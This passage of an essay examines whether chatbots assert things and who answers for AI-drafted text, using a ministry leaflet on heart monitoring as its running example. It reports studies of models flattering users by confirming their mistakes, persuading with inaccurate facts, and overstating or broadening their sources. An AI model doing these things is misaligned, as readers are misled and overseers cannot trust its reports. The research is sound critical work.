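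Magnus does believe an online retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock, although the website has no concern for the truth either. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that when people seem to rely on a machine, another person has almost always vouched for it already. The retailer runs the website and answers for its contents, so the shopper is really relying on the retailer.

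### Simulated assertion

Sparrow and Flenady build on Brandom's view that asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. If machines can't be responsible for their actions, they can't assert anything. Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener who knows the parrot's record can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't committed itself to the claim that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green. If the listener then says the thing is red, she has to answer for that claim herself.

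Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, calls chatbot outputs simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts". Chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims on request, but no agent takes on the commitments that normally go with doing so. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, the article under discussion, rejects two alternatives. The first is "proxy assertion", in which the chatbot speaks for someone else, such as its owner, but in ordinary use there is often no clearly identifiable person or body for whom it speaks. The second is "proto-assertion", in which chatbots are partway to asserting, like children learning to talk. Against this, the article argues that models follow statistical patterns in words and don't have even a partial grasp of what counts as a reason. A third view, that users treat the output as assertion in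 a kind of make-believe, fits better with the idea of simulation.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly holds that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of testimony more consistently than they preserve who said something or what counted against it. If so, a generated sentence could sound just like a ministry's leaflet without keeping any trace of the trial.

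Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think we should take seriously the claim that chatbots assert things, although they also find the objections weighty. Löhr points out that "assertion" and "promise" are the only words we have for what chatbots seem to do, and that both normally imply commitments. Löhr doesn't think that treating the chatbot as a proxy for its owner removes the problem. Either chatbots don't speak at all, or we must broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and Löhr prefers to broaden it.

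A more capable model won't necessarily be answerable for what it says. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that commitment depends on having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and that no level of ability is enough by itself to give you one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI such a position. For now, a checker can leave that question open too and ask what would happen, and to whom, if the sentence turned out to be false.

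### A small test of a chatbot's commitments

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested one answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet against Brandom's standard. In November 2025, Muhammad asked the model for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The answer defended adults' freedom to choose and said AI companions could give isolated people "genuine comfort". It acknowledged risks such as dependency and concluded that regulation was better than a ban.

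Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, comparing AI companions with social media and dating apps, which governments regulate but don't ban. It never explained why people's freedom to choose should still count for as much if companies were manipulating the choice.

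The next prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. Claude replied that this would create "significant tension" with what it had said earlier, and that prohibition "becomes more defensible". But it kept the revision conditional and never said that its claim about comfort had been wrong. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing a revision than at making one.

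This seems a little harsh. Muhammad's studies were hypothetical, and a careful person might also decline to withdraw a claim over hypothetical evidence. Muhammad replies that Claude used caution to describe the defeat of its claim without accepting that defeat, and that caution itself isn't the problem. Muhammad answers the objection that people hedge in the same way by saying that others can later hold a person to what they said.

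The test covered one topic in one short exchange, wasn't repeated, and didn't include people answering the same prompts. It can't show how often Claude Sonnet responds like this, and it shows even less about other or later models. The method may be more useful than the result, because a checker could show the ministry's spokesman a finding that contradicts his claim and see whether he withdraws it, and whether he also withdraws what depended on it.

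### When a person or body signs the text

When a chatbot answers under its own name, the reader may struggle to find anyone who accepts responsibility for a particular sentence. But the ministry put its name on the leaflet's cover, so the reader knows whose claims they are, and the difficulty with proxy assertion largely disappears.

The ministry commits itself to the claim by publishing it under its name, even if nobody there checked it. If nobody read the leaflet, the ministry can be committed to the claim without being entitled to make it. The official can't escape that commitment by saying he never read the leaflet, just as people normally can't escape a contract by saying they signed it without reading it.

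A signature therefore gives the reader someone to hold responsible for the claim, but it may be poor evidence that anyone thought about it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an email in which a respected colleague tried to choose the right words deserves more weight than a generated one that has only their "passive after-the-fact assent". Active editing would add more weight, but it is harder than it looks. Magnus observes that his own rough drafts are explicit about what he is reporting and what he is guessing. A generated draft may state both in the same tone, so its editor has to check the facts as well as the prose.

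The signatory doesn't need to understand everything that happens inside the model. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed the system over time and found it reliable. For instance, the ministry might have compared fifty of the model's summaries with the originals before using the model for leaflets. The ministry would then be somewhat entitled to rely on the next summary, though less than if it had read the consultants' report.

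### Dividing the responsibility

If the checker complains, the ministry may reply that the AI dropped the age limit. Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, would say that this reply, even if true, excuses the ministry without justifying the claim. The ministry still has to support the claim or withdraw the leaflet.

The ministry can remain committed to what it said even when someone else is largely at fault. Suppose the company operating the assistant had told it to leave out "technical detail" and hadn't mentioned this to the ministry. The company would deserve much of the blame and would owe the ministry an explanation. The ministry would still owe the patient a correction, because it told her that monitoring worked. Both duties can hold at once because, as Löhr points out, duties are owed to particular people.

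The developer, the company that trained the model, is further removed from the words. Löhr retells an example from Andreas Matthias in which an elevator that learns from traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that particular delay, but might be responsible for selling the elevator without describing such dangers in the manual. Similarly, a developer can hardly answer for every sentence its model produces, but it can answer for what it told customers about the model's known faults.

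An auditor of the leaflet could divide her questions like this:

| Party | What it answers for | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory: the ministry | The published claim and what follows from it | What supports this claim? Who approved it, and what did they read? Who will correct it? |
| Drafter: the official who used the model | The choice of source, the request to the model and the checks on the result | What did you give the model, and what did you ask for? What did you change afterwards? Do you still have the drafts? |
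| Operator: the organisation that set up the assistant | The standing instructions and the choice of model | Do the instructions favour any product, or tell the model to leave things out? Which version was running that day? |
| Developer: the company that trained the model | Its account of what the model does well and badly | How often do its summaries lose qualifications? What did you tell operators about this? |

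One person or organization may fill several of these roles. If the official had written the leaflet for his own website, he would be both signatory and drafter, and a ministry that ran its own assistant would also be the operator. The model has no row because, on the views that currently seem safest to act on, it can't owe the patient anything. The auditor may still learn something by giving it the same text again.

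Drafts are especially valuable because readers can check them instead of relying on the author's assurance. In the comments on the forum essay, one reader worried about a post that its author had written with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited. The post included personal memories, which would have been worthless if the model had invented them. The author published the original draft, and the reader found two of the first-person passages in it word for word.

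The auditor should also be wary of sentences in which "the AI" decided something. AIhub warns that describing a system's independence as moral agency can help people deflect responsibility. She can ask who chose to use the system for this task and who could have stopped the leaflet.

The opposite mistake is to blame whoever handled the text last. Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people responsible for claims they never vouched for and perhaps couldn't have. Imagine that the ministry gives a junior official forty generated summaries to approve in an afternoon, without the reports behind them. By initialling the leaflet, he commits the ministry to its claim, but the manager who designed the job is more to blame than he is for the missing age limit. The auditor should ask whether he had the source, enough time to read it and the authority to refuse.

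## Judging what signs of credibility are worth

Most people who pick up the leaflet will never question the official who initialled it or see the consultants' report. They decide whether to believe it mainly by whether it is clear, gives figures, cites research and is confident in tone. Readers have long relied on these signs with reasonable success, but a language model can now produce all of them at almost no cost.

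### Why good writing used to be evidence

In 2010, Sperber and colleagues proposed that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) describes these mechanisms as working while the hearer is still making sense of the message. They respond to how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems, to hesitation or excessive confidence, to what is at stake, and to whether the message fits what the hearer already knows. Some of this sensitivity seems to be innate, and people learn the rest, much as they learn to be wary of salesmen.

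Hearers provisionally accept a message if, while being vigilant, they find no reason to doubt it. This resembles the anti-reductionist's default right to believe, except that it describes what people do, not what they are entitled to do. People will therefore believe a source that never arouses suspicion, even if it hasn't shown that it is trustworthy.

Well-written prose rarely makes readers suspicious. Maynard cites research showing that people tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to process. In 2015, Fazio and colleagues found this even for statements that contradicted what participants knew, and another study found the same effect despite explicit warnings.

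Trusting clear, detailed writing made sense when a person had to write every sentence. Explaining how home monitoring affects heart patients, with the right terms and figures in a sensible order, took hours, and someone who knew nothing about the subject would usually have revealed their ignorance. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described signals of this kind, which work because capable people can produce them more easily than everyone else. A well-informed writer could produce a clear, detailed report in a few days, while an ignorant one would have needed months and rarely bothered. Readers could therefore learn something about the writer even when they couldn't check the contents.

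### Honest non-signals

Maynard argues that models break this connection without faking anything. A chatbot's prose really is fluent, its answers are responsive, and it has no commission to earn. He calls such characteristics "honest non-signals" because the system does have them, but they don't carry the information they would in a person.

Readers already discount many signals that are easy to produce, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is "the best", because they know that anyone can say it and that the advertiser wants their money. Maynard thinks they don't discount generated text in the same way because it looks as if it took effort, has no visible motive and responds to their own question. But this difference seems to depend largely on what readers know. Once they realise that a good paragraph takes no effort to generate, they can discount it too. There may also be a motive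 they don't see, since the organisation that deploys a model can have plenty to gain.

He proposes four ways a model might get past a reader's vigilance. Its text is easy to process even when it is produced without understanding. It comes across as warm and competent, like a good doctor, though it has nothing to lose by being wrong. People may also ask a chatbot to judge for them whether an argument is sound or a source trustworthy. Finally, developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, which rewards agreeing with the user. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that human raters, and the automated raters used in training, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake to a correct one.

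Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that still needs direct tests. The evidence that people hand over their judgement to AI is especially thin. A study of 666 people found that frequent users of AI were less disposed to think critically, but people who dislike thinking critically may use AI more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials, which avoid that problem. But the trials measured how people perform without help, which is quite different from deciding whether to believe a ministry.

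Maynard expects weaker effects when people have been warned, know the subject well, or are comparing several sources. He also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to notice problems. But he admits that the same experience might make them better judges.

### Putting a number on polish

A likelihood ratio measures how much a cue should change a reader's confidence in a claim. It is the probability of the cue if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The reader multiplies her initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get her new odds.

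In an invented case, a reader wants to know whether anybody checked a report before publishing it. Polished text once appeared in 80% of checked reports and 20% of unchecked ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4. If she initially thought the report was as likely to have been checked as not, polished text raises her odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% probability that it was checked.

Now suppose that models have made nearly everything polished, so that the rates are 95% and 90%. The ratio falls to about 1.06, and the same text justifies a probability of only

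0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

A reader who keeps using the old ratio will still be 80% confident, which is 29 points too high. She is as careful as before, but her method fails because the writing in unchecked reports has improved much more than the writing in checked ones.

Clumsy writing is also a weaker warning sign than it was, and she will rarely see it. It would have lowered her estimate from 50% to 20% at the old rates, but lowers it only to 33% at the new ones.

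The reader may also need to lower her starting estimate of how likely a report is to have been checked. If unchecked reports become so easy to write that only a quarter of all reports have been checked, polished text leaves her estimate at about 26%. She should also be careful about combining cues. Two independent cues, each four times as common in checked reports as in unchecked ones, would once have raised her estimate from 50% to 94%. If one model supplies both polish and detail on request, she learns very little from the detail once she has noticed the polish.

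### Where written signals have lost value

Real rates for government leaflets would be hard to find, but economists have measured something similar in job applications. On Freelancer.com, workers bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, scored proposals mainly on how closely they engaged with the advertised job. Before language models came into wide use, scoring one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as cutting the price by about $26. After March 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. In the earlier period, workers who spent more time on their proposals wrote better ones, and that effort predicted whether they would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, higher scores were associated with less effort.

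Even in the earlier period, employers valued signs that the worker had read the advertisement, while more general qualities, such as clear English, a professional tone and a mention of relevant skills, had no detectable value to them. So polish was already a poor guide in this market. The useful sign was attention to the particular job, which models can now imitate too.

The paper's most striking figures are that employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation in which employers learn nothing from written proposals, not from observed changes in hiring.

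In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used more than 5 million cover letters to study how employers on the same platform behaved when it introduced the tool in 2023. The association between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. It was about 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for the rest, so workers who tailored their letters themselves probably benefited less from doing so too, although some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT.

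In science, complex prose may even have become a sign of weaker work when researchers write with a language model. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, or papers posted before peer review. They used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used a model. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without a model, but a worse chance among papers written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

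In terms of the invented example, the likelihood ratio would have dropped below 1. If 80% of checked reports and 90% of unchecked ones were polished, polish would lower the probability that a report had been checked from 50% to 47%. But the preprint result is only a correlation, and researchers with weaker results may have been more inclined to use a model. The measure of complexity was also crude, because it was based on sentence and word length. The data end in June 2024, and models write much better now.

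### References and expressions of doubt

References ought to be a better sign of credibility than good prose because a reader can look them up. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, presented at the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how much references reassure people. In March 2024, the 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website. The answers had zero, one or five numbered citations, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some of those who saw citations got links chosen at random from other people's questions.

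Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the body directly compares random citations with no citations only where participants had checked citations. There the average ratings were 7.55 for random citations and 7.73 for none, which are too close to tell apart, so irrelevant citations seem to add no trust once someone has checked them.

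Participants checked citations in just under 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976), and checking meant only holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but they chose to check, so their suspicion may have come first.

The researchers added even the relevant citations after ChatGPT had written its answers, by running a web search on each answer and attaching the top results. Those pages may well have supported the answers, but ChatGPT hadn't used them, so a participant who took them for its sources was mistaken. Models also sometimes cite works that don't exist, which is easier to discover than a citation that misrepresents a real work.

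An admission of doubt might get more people to check a source. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, showed people a chatbot's answers to quiz questions, with or without the words "I'm not sure". Each answer had a source that either supported it or was plainly unrelated. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those to which it was unrelated.

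This pilot had only six participants, and its results are odd. Pooling the trials implies that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with a mismatched source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although they had no obvious way to tell which was which. Doubt plausibly prompts checking, but this study is too small to establish that.

Models can also easily generate expressions of doubt. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, separates genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", such as a remark about how complex the question is. Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models. Performed hesitancy appeared about 11 times per hundred sentences in the models' essays and about 6 times in each human group's. The models also grouped things in threes nearly twice as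 often as the experts.

Bakhshi combines such counts into a score for rhetoric that outruns its evidence:

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) / (genuine markers + 1)

Each quantity is a count per sentence. The models averaged 0.017, the non-experts 0.012 and the experts 0.009. But a text with no performed hesitancy scores zero, however extravagant its claims, because the formula multiplies the quantities. "A proven way of keeping patients out of hospital" would therefore score well. The score also doesn't measure the evidence itself, so adding "one trial suggests" would improve it even if there had been no trial. Bakhshi used a language model to label the texts, without a full comparison against human labellers. The models that wrote the texts had also been told to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have affected how they hedged.

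The distinction is more useful to a checker than the score, because she can apply it to each hedge in a leaflet. "In patients over 75" limits the claim, and a critic could hold the ministry to that limit. A phrase like "in a complex and evolving field" sets no limit that a critic could hold it to.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

Specific facts seem a safer sign of credibility than tone, because an author who gives them can be shown to be wrong. They also make models persuasive, according to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports three experiments involving 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, a model tried to move the participant towards a particular position.

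Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry, added less than half a point on average.

The instruction to use facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. Another model rated the claims, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

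The amount of information seems to have persuaded participants, rather than the false claims in it. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors that came with the information are still a problem for a reader, because the March GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and nobody can check that many in nine minutes.

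These experiments mainly compared AI conversations to no persuasion at all and to a 200-word message written by a model. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the messages, so a printed leaflet is probably less persuasive than a chatbot. Maynard cites the experiments as showing that AI messages persuade better than human ones, but that was not their main comparison.

Mercier argued in 2020 that people are much harder to persuade than such results suggest. According to Maynard's summary, Mercier gathered evidence that most mass persuasion fails because people are sceptical of new claims, particularly those that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. The UK experiments don't rule this out. The participants were paid, and few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot at home. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, somewhat less than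 half of the effect remained. And people who shift their opinion by ten points after hearing many factual claims, most of them true, are not obviously gullible.

People can also shift their views where one would expect them to be stubborn. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in Nature, in which a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

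Even if Mercier is right, the defences he describes would give the patient little protection against the leaflet's claim. She probably has no earlier opinion about home monitoring that the claim would contradict, and the ministry is a familiar source that she generally trusts.

### Learning new signs

People learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn more quickly how to judge generated text. The employers on Freelancer.com had begun to adjust within a month. They gave less weight to letters and more to workers' reputation scores, whose association with callbacks rose by 22%. A history of good reviews is harder to produce than a letter, but relying on it favours established workers over newcomers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will likewise fall back on well-known authors and institutions.

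University admissions officers also seem to have learned to penalize AI-written essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme forbade AI-written essays, but in the 2025 cycle detection software classed at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each essay classed this way was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for other differences between applicants. The gap grew to 2.6 points after also adjusting for writing quality, which AI had generally improved.

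In a separate test, officers who saw one AI-written essay and one human essay would have picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for how the software classified the essays. But the software classified about a third of the essays they thought more likely to be AI-written as human. Other readers may do worse. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on telling AI content from human work, puts accuracy for documents such as personal statements and academic manuscripts at 58%.

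A patient who recognises a model's style in a leaflet still wouldn't know whether anyone had checked it. A careful ministry might use a model and then compare every sentence with the trial, and a careless official might write something false by hand. Suppose that 60% of checked leaflets and 75% of unchecked ones sound generated. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, so noticing the style should lower a 50% prior that the leaflet was checked only to 44%.

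Signs of credibility are worth more when they are hard to produce without doing the work, or when the author will suffer if they turn out to be false. A model can write "one trial of 1,200 heart-failure patients over 75" as easily as "studies show". But a checker can look for the trial described in the first phrase, and the ministry can expect embarrassment if she finds that it doesn't match the description.

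## Comparing the claim with its source

Once the checker has the trial report, she can compare it with what the ministry published. True sentences can also mislead, so she needs separate tests for distortion, omission and under-specification. Three rewrites of the trial's result, each with one main fault, show how the tests work, although real sentences often combine the faults.

### Testing for distortion

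Suppose the ministry had written, "Home monitoring prevents one in five admissions among older people." To test this for distortion, the checker compares its scope, strength, quantity and causal wording with the trial's, and asks of each whether the ministry's version suggests a conclusion that the trial's doesn't.

| | The trial | The rewrite | Unsupported conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
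| Scope | Heart-failure patients over 75, over six months | Older people, with no time limit | A healthy 68-year-old would benefit for years |
| Strength | One trial, with an interval that nearly reaches zero | A general fact in the present tense | Researchers have settled the question |
| Quantity | 5 fewer patients in every 100 went into hospital | One in five admissions | Of every 100 people monitored, 20 avoid going into hospital |
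| Causal wording | Fewer patients went into hospital when a device sent their readings to a clinic | Monitoring prevents admissions | The device works by itself, whatever the clinic does with the readings |

The quantity is the hardest of these to judge, because 5 is a fifth of 25 but "one in five" leaves out the uncertainty in the figure. The monitored patients' rate was 0.80 times the others', and the standard error of that ratio's logarithm is √(0.80/120 + 0.75/150), or about 0.108. This gives a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.99, so the true reduction could be anything from 1% to 35%. The trial also counted patients admitted to hospital rather than admissions, and one patient can be admitted several times. If the monitored patients who were admitted had more repeat admissions than the others, monitoring might not have reduced total admissions at all.

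Small grammatical changes often reveal that a summary has distorted its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three such changes. A summary may replace a claim about particular patients with a "generic", which describes a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". It may also change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation.

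In one example, a study concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the original conclusion. Other examples are much milder. In one, the summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that linked weight-loss surgery to less cancer, and few readers would draw a different conclusion from that change.

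Generics are risky partly because people read them differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research findings to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Different participants saw each finding as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople thought the generics applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. So a researcher who writes "monitoring reduces admissions" may mean the patients in the trial, while a patient reading it takes it to apply to everyone. The checker should judge the sentence by what its audience is likely to understand.

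A claim can also become stronger when a model leaves out who made it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how chatbots answer questions about the news. In an example from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which a politician had given that opinion.

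Bakhshi uses Brandom's idea of entitlement to point out that readers may treat an overstated claim as a sound premise for further reasoning. For example, a council that believed the rewrite might buy devices for all its care homes, and nobody would trace the wasted money to the word "prevents".

### Testing for omission

The second rewrite is accurate: "In a trial of 1,200 heart-failure patients over 75, 20% of those with home monitoring went into hospital within six months, compared with 25% of the others." It passes the test for distortion, but it leaves out the deaths and the funder.

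To test for omission, the checker puts the missing fact back and asks whether a reasonable reader would now conclude something different. A patient might infer from the rewrite that monitoring would help her live longer, since people who stay out of hospital are usually in better health. If she learned that deaths didn't differ, she would no longer have grounds for thinking so. Monitoring might still have a small effect on deaths, which a six-month trial of this size could easily miss.

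She might also assume that nobody with a stake in the result had paid for the trial, when in fact the manufacturer had. The funding doesn't change the 20% or the 25%, but it gives her a reason to ask who chose what to measure and whether the company paid for other trials it never published.

Restoring the colour of the device would not change the reader's conclusion. Every summary leaves out nearly everything, so a checker who treated each missing fact as a fault would reject every summary. Whether an omission matters also depends on what the reader wants to know. A hospital manager estimating how many patients will need a bed this winter might reasonably care less about the deaths than a patient would. The checker should therefore decide whose conclusion she is testing before she starts.

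A missing fact can reverse the impression a number gives. In another answer the EBU describes, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which most readers would take to mean about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. The answer omitted the number investigated and distorted the source by saying that all 219 had been analysed. The 86% may not hold for the other 190 disasters, because the well-documented ones may not have been typical.

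### Testing for under-specification

The third rewrite is "Studies show monitoring can significantly improve outcomes." The checker asks what observation would show that this claim is false, and who would be held responsible if it were.

Almost no observation could show that the claim is false. "Can" means only that monitoring sometimes helps. "Outcomes" might mean admissions, deaths or peace of mind, so a bad result on one wouldn't rule out an improvement in another. "Significantly" could have its everyday meaning or its statistical one. A critic would have to show that monitoring had never improved anything for anybody. She also couldn't ask particular researchers for the evidence, because "studies" doesn't identify any.

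A reader may still conclude from the claim that several studies agree, that the benefit is large, that monitored patients live longer or feel better, and that all this applies to her own illness. The trial supports none of these conclusions. A sentence such as "Over six months, monitoring reduced the share of heart-failure patients over 75 who went into hospital" is easier to refute, because a larger trial that found no difference would count against it.

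*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls vague wording of this kind "weasel words", with examples such as "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." The label can be hard to apply because properly cautious sentences also use "studies suggest" and "may". Bakhshi gives this example of one: "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory." Evidence could count against Bakhshi's sentence because it names a cause and a particular kind of memory, whereas "results" in the first example could be anything. Neither sentence identifies its studies, so both need a reference before a reader can find out who is responsible for them.

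People's impressions don't settle such cases well. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify weasel words and other misleading forms, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checker will probably learn more by asking what would count against a sentence than whether it sounds evasive.

A reader may have to check several sources to find out who is responsible for a claim. A response from Google's Gemini attributed a contested claim about a public figure to a Wikipedia page and noted that the page "references sources". According to the EBU, the page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a newspaper article behind a paywall. A reader who got as far as the paywall still wouldn't have known who first made the claim.

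### How often models overstate their sources

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, mostly abstracts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion that was generic, in the present tense or phrased as a recommendation. When the models were simply asked for a summary, such conclusions appeared in 46 of DeepSeek's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Nearly all the changes made the conclusions broader. ChatGPT-4o, for example, broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of 3.

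The paper treats Anthropic's Claude models as an exception because their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This seems a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the originals. The test narrowly failed to rule out chance as the explanation, but that does not show that the model was faithful.

People did better on a similar task. Experts summarised 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, and their summaries did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which slightly distorts the result. If half of the experts' summaries had contained broad conclusions,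 odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, or about 1.7 times as many. Peters and Chin-Yee note that these experts wrote for other experts, and that a university press office might exaggerate more.

Their method can't show how many of the broader conclusions were unjustified, because it records changes in wording and doesn't assess the evidence. The models are also from March 2025 or earlier. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett address both problems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). They tested seven systems, built on much newer models, that look up documents and write reports with citations. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion from several sources that is stronger or broader than those sources together justify.

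An automated procedure picked out the main conclusions of each report. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for support for each conclusion, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. After the evidence was sorted by topic, an automated judge scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. The results below are for the largest of their four sets of questions, which yielded between 404 and 445 conclusions per system.

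| System | Material or severe smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. The judge received every limitation an agent could find, so it may have been stricter than an ordinary reader. Combining dozens of documents is also harder than shortening one summary for a leaflet. Even so, a quarter is a high rate for the best system, because readers were most likely to remember these conclusions.

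Results for news are older and easier to misread. For the EBU study, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU was still using this figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

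The journalists rated answers to questions, not summaries of a given article, so the 45% figure does not measure how often chatbots distort the articles they summarise. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which includes giving no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need. The overall rate ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, which the EBU suggests may be partly because they applied the criteria differently.

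The assistants seemed to be improving. In the BBC's own part of the work, 51% of 362 answers had a significant problem in the first round, compared with 37% of 237 in the second. The first round had mostly used paid versions, so the improvement may have been larger than it looks. All these assistants have since changed, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's versions fail.

More recent tests suggest that models still leave out the limits on a claim. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeatedly asked leading chatbots 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were accurate. But when rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented one nation's rules as if they applied to all four, much as the first rewrite extends a finding about heart-failure patients to older people.

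### How the faults arise without intent

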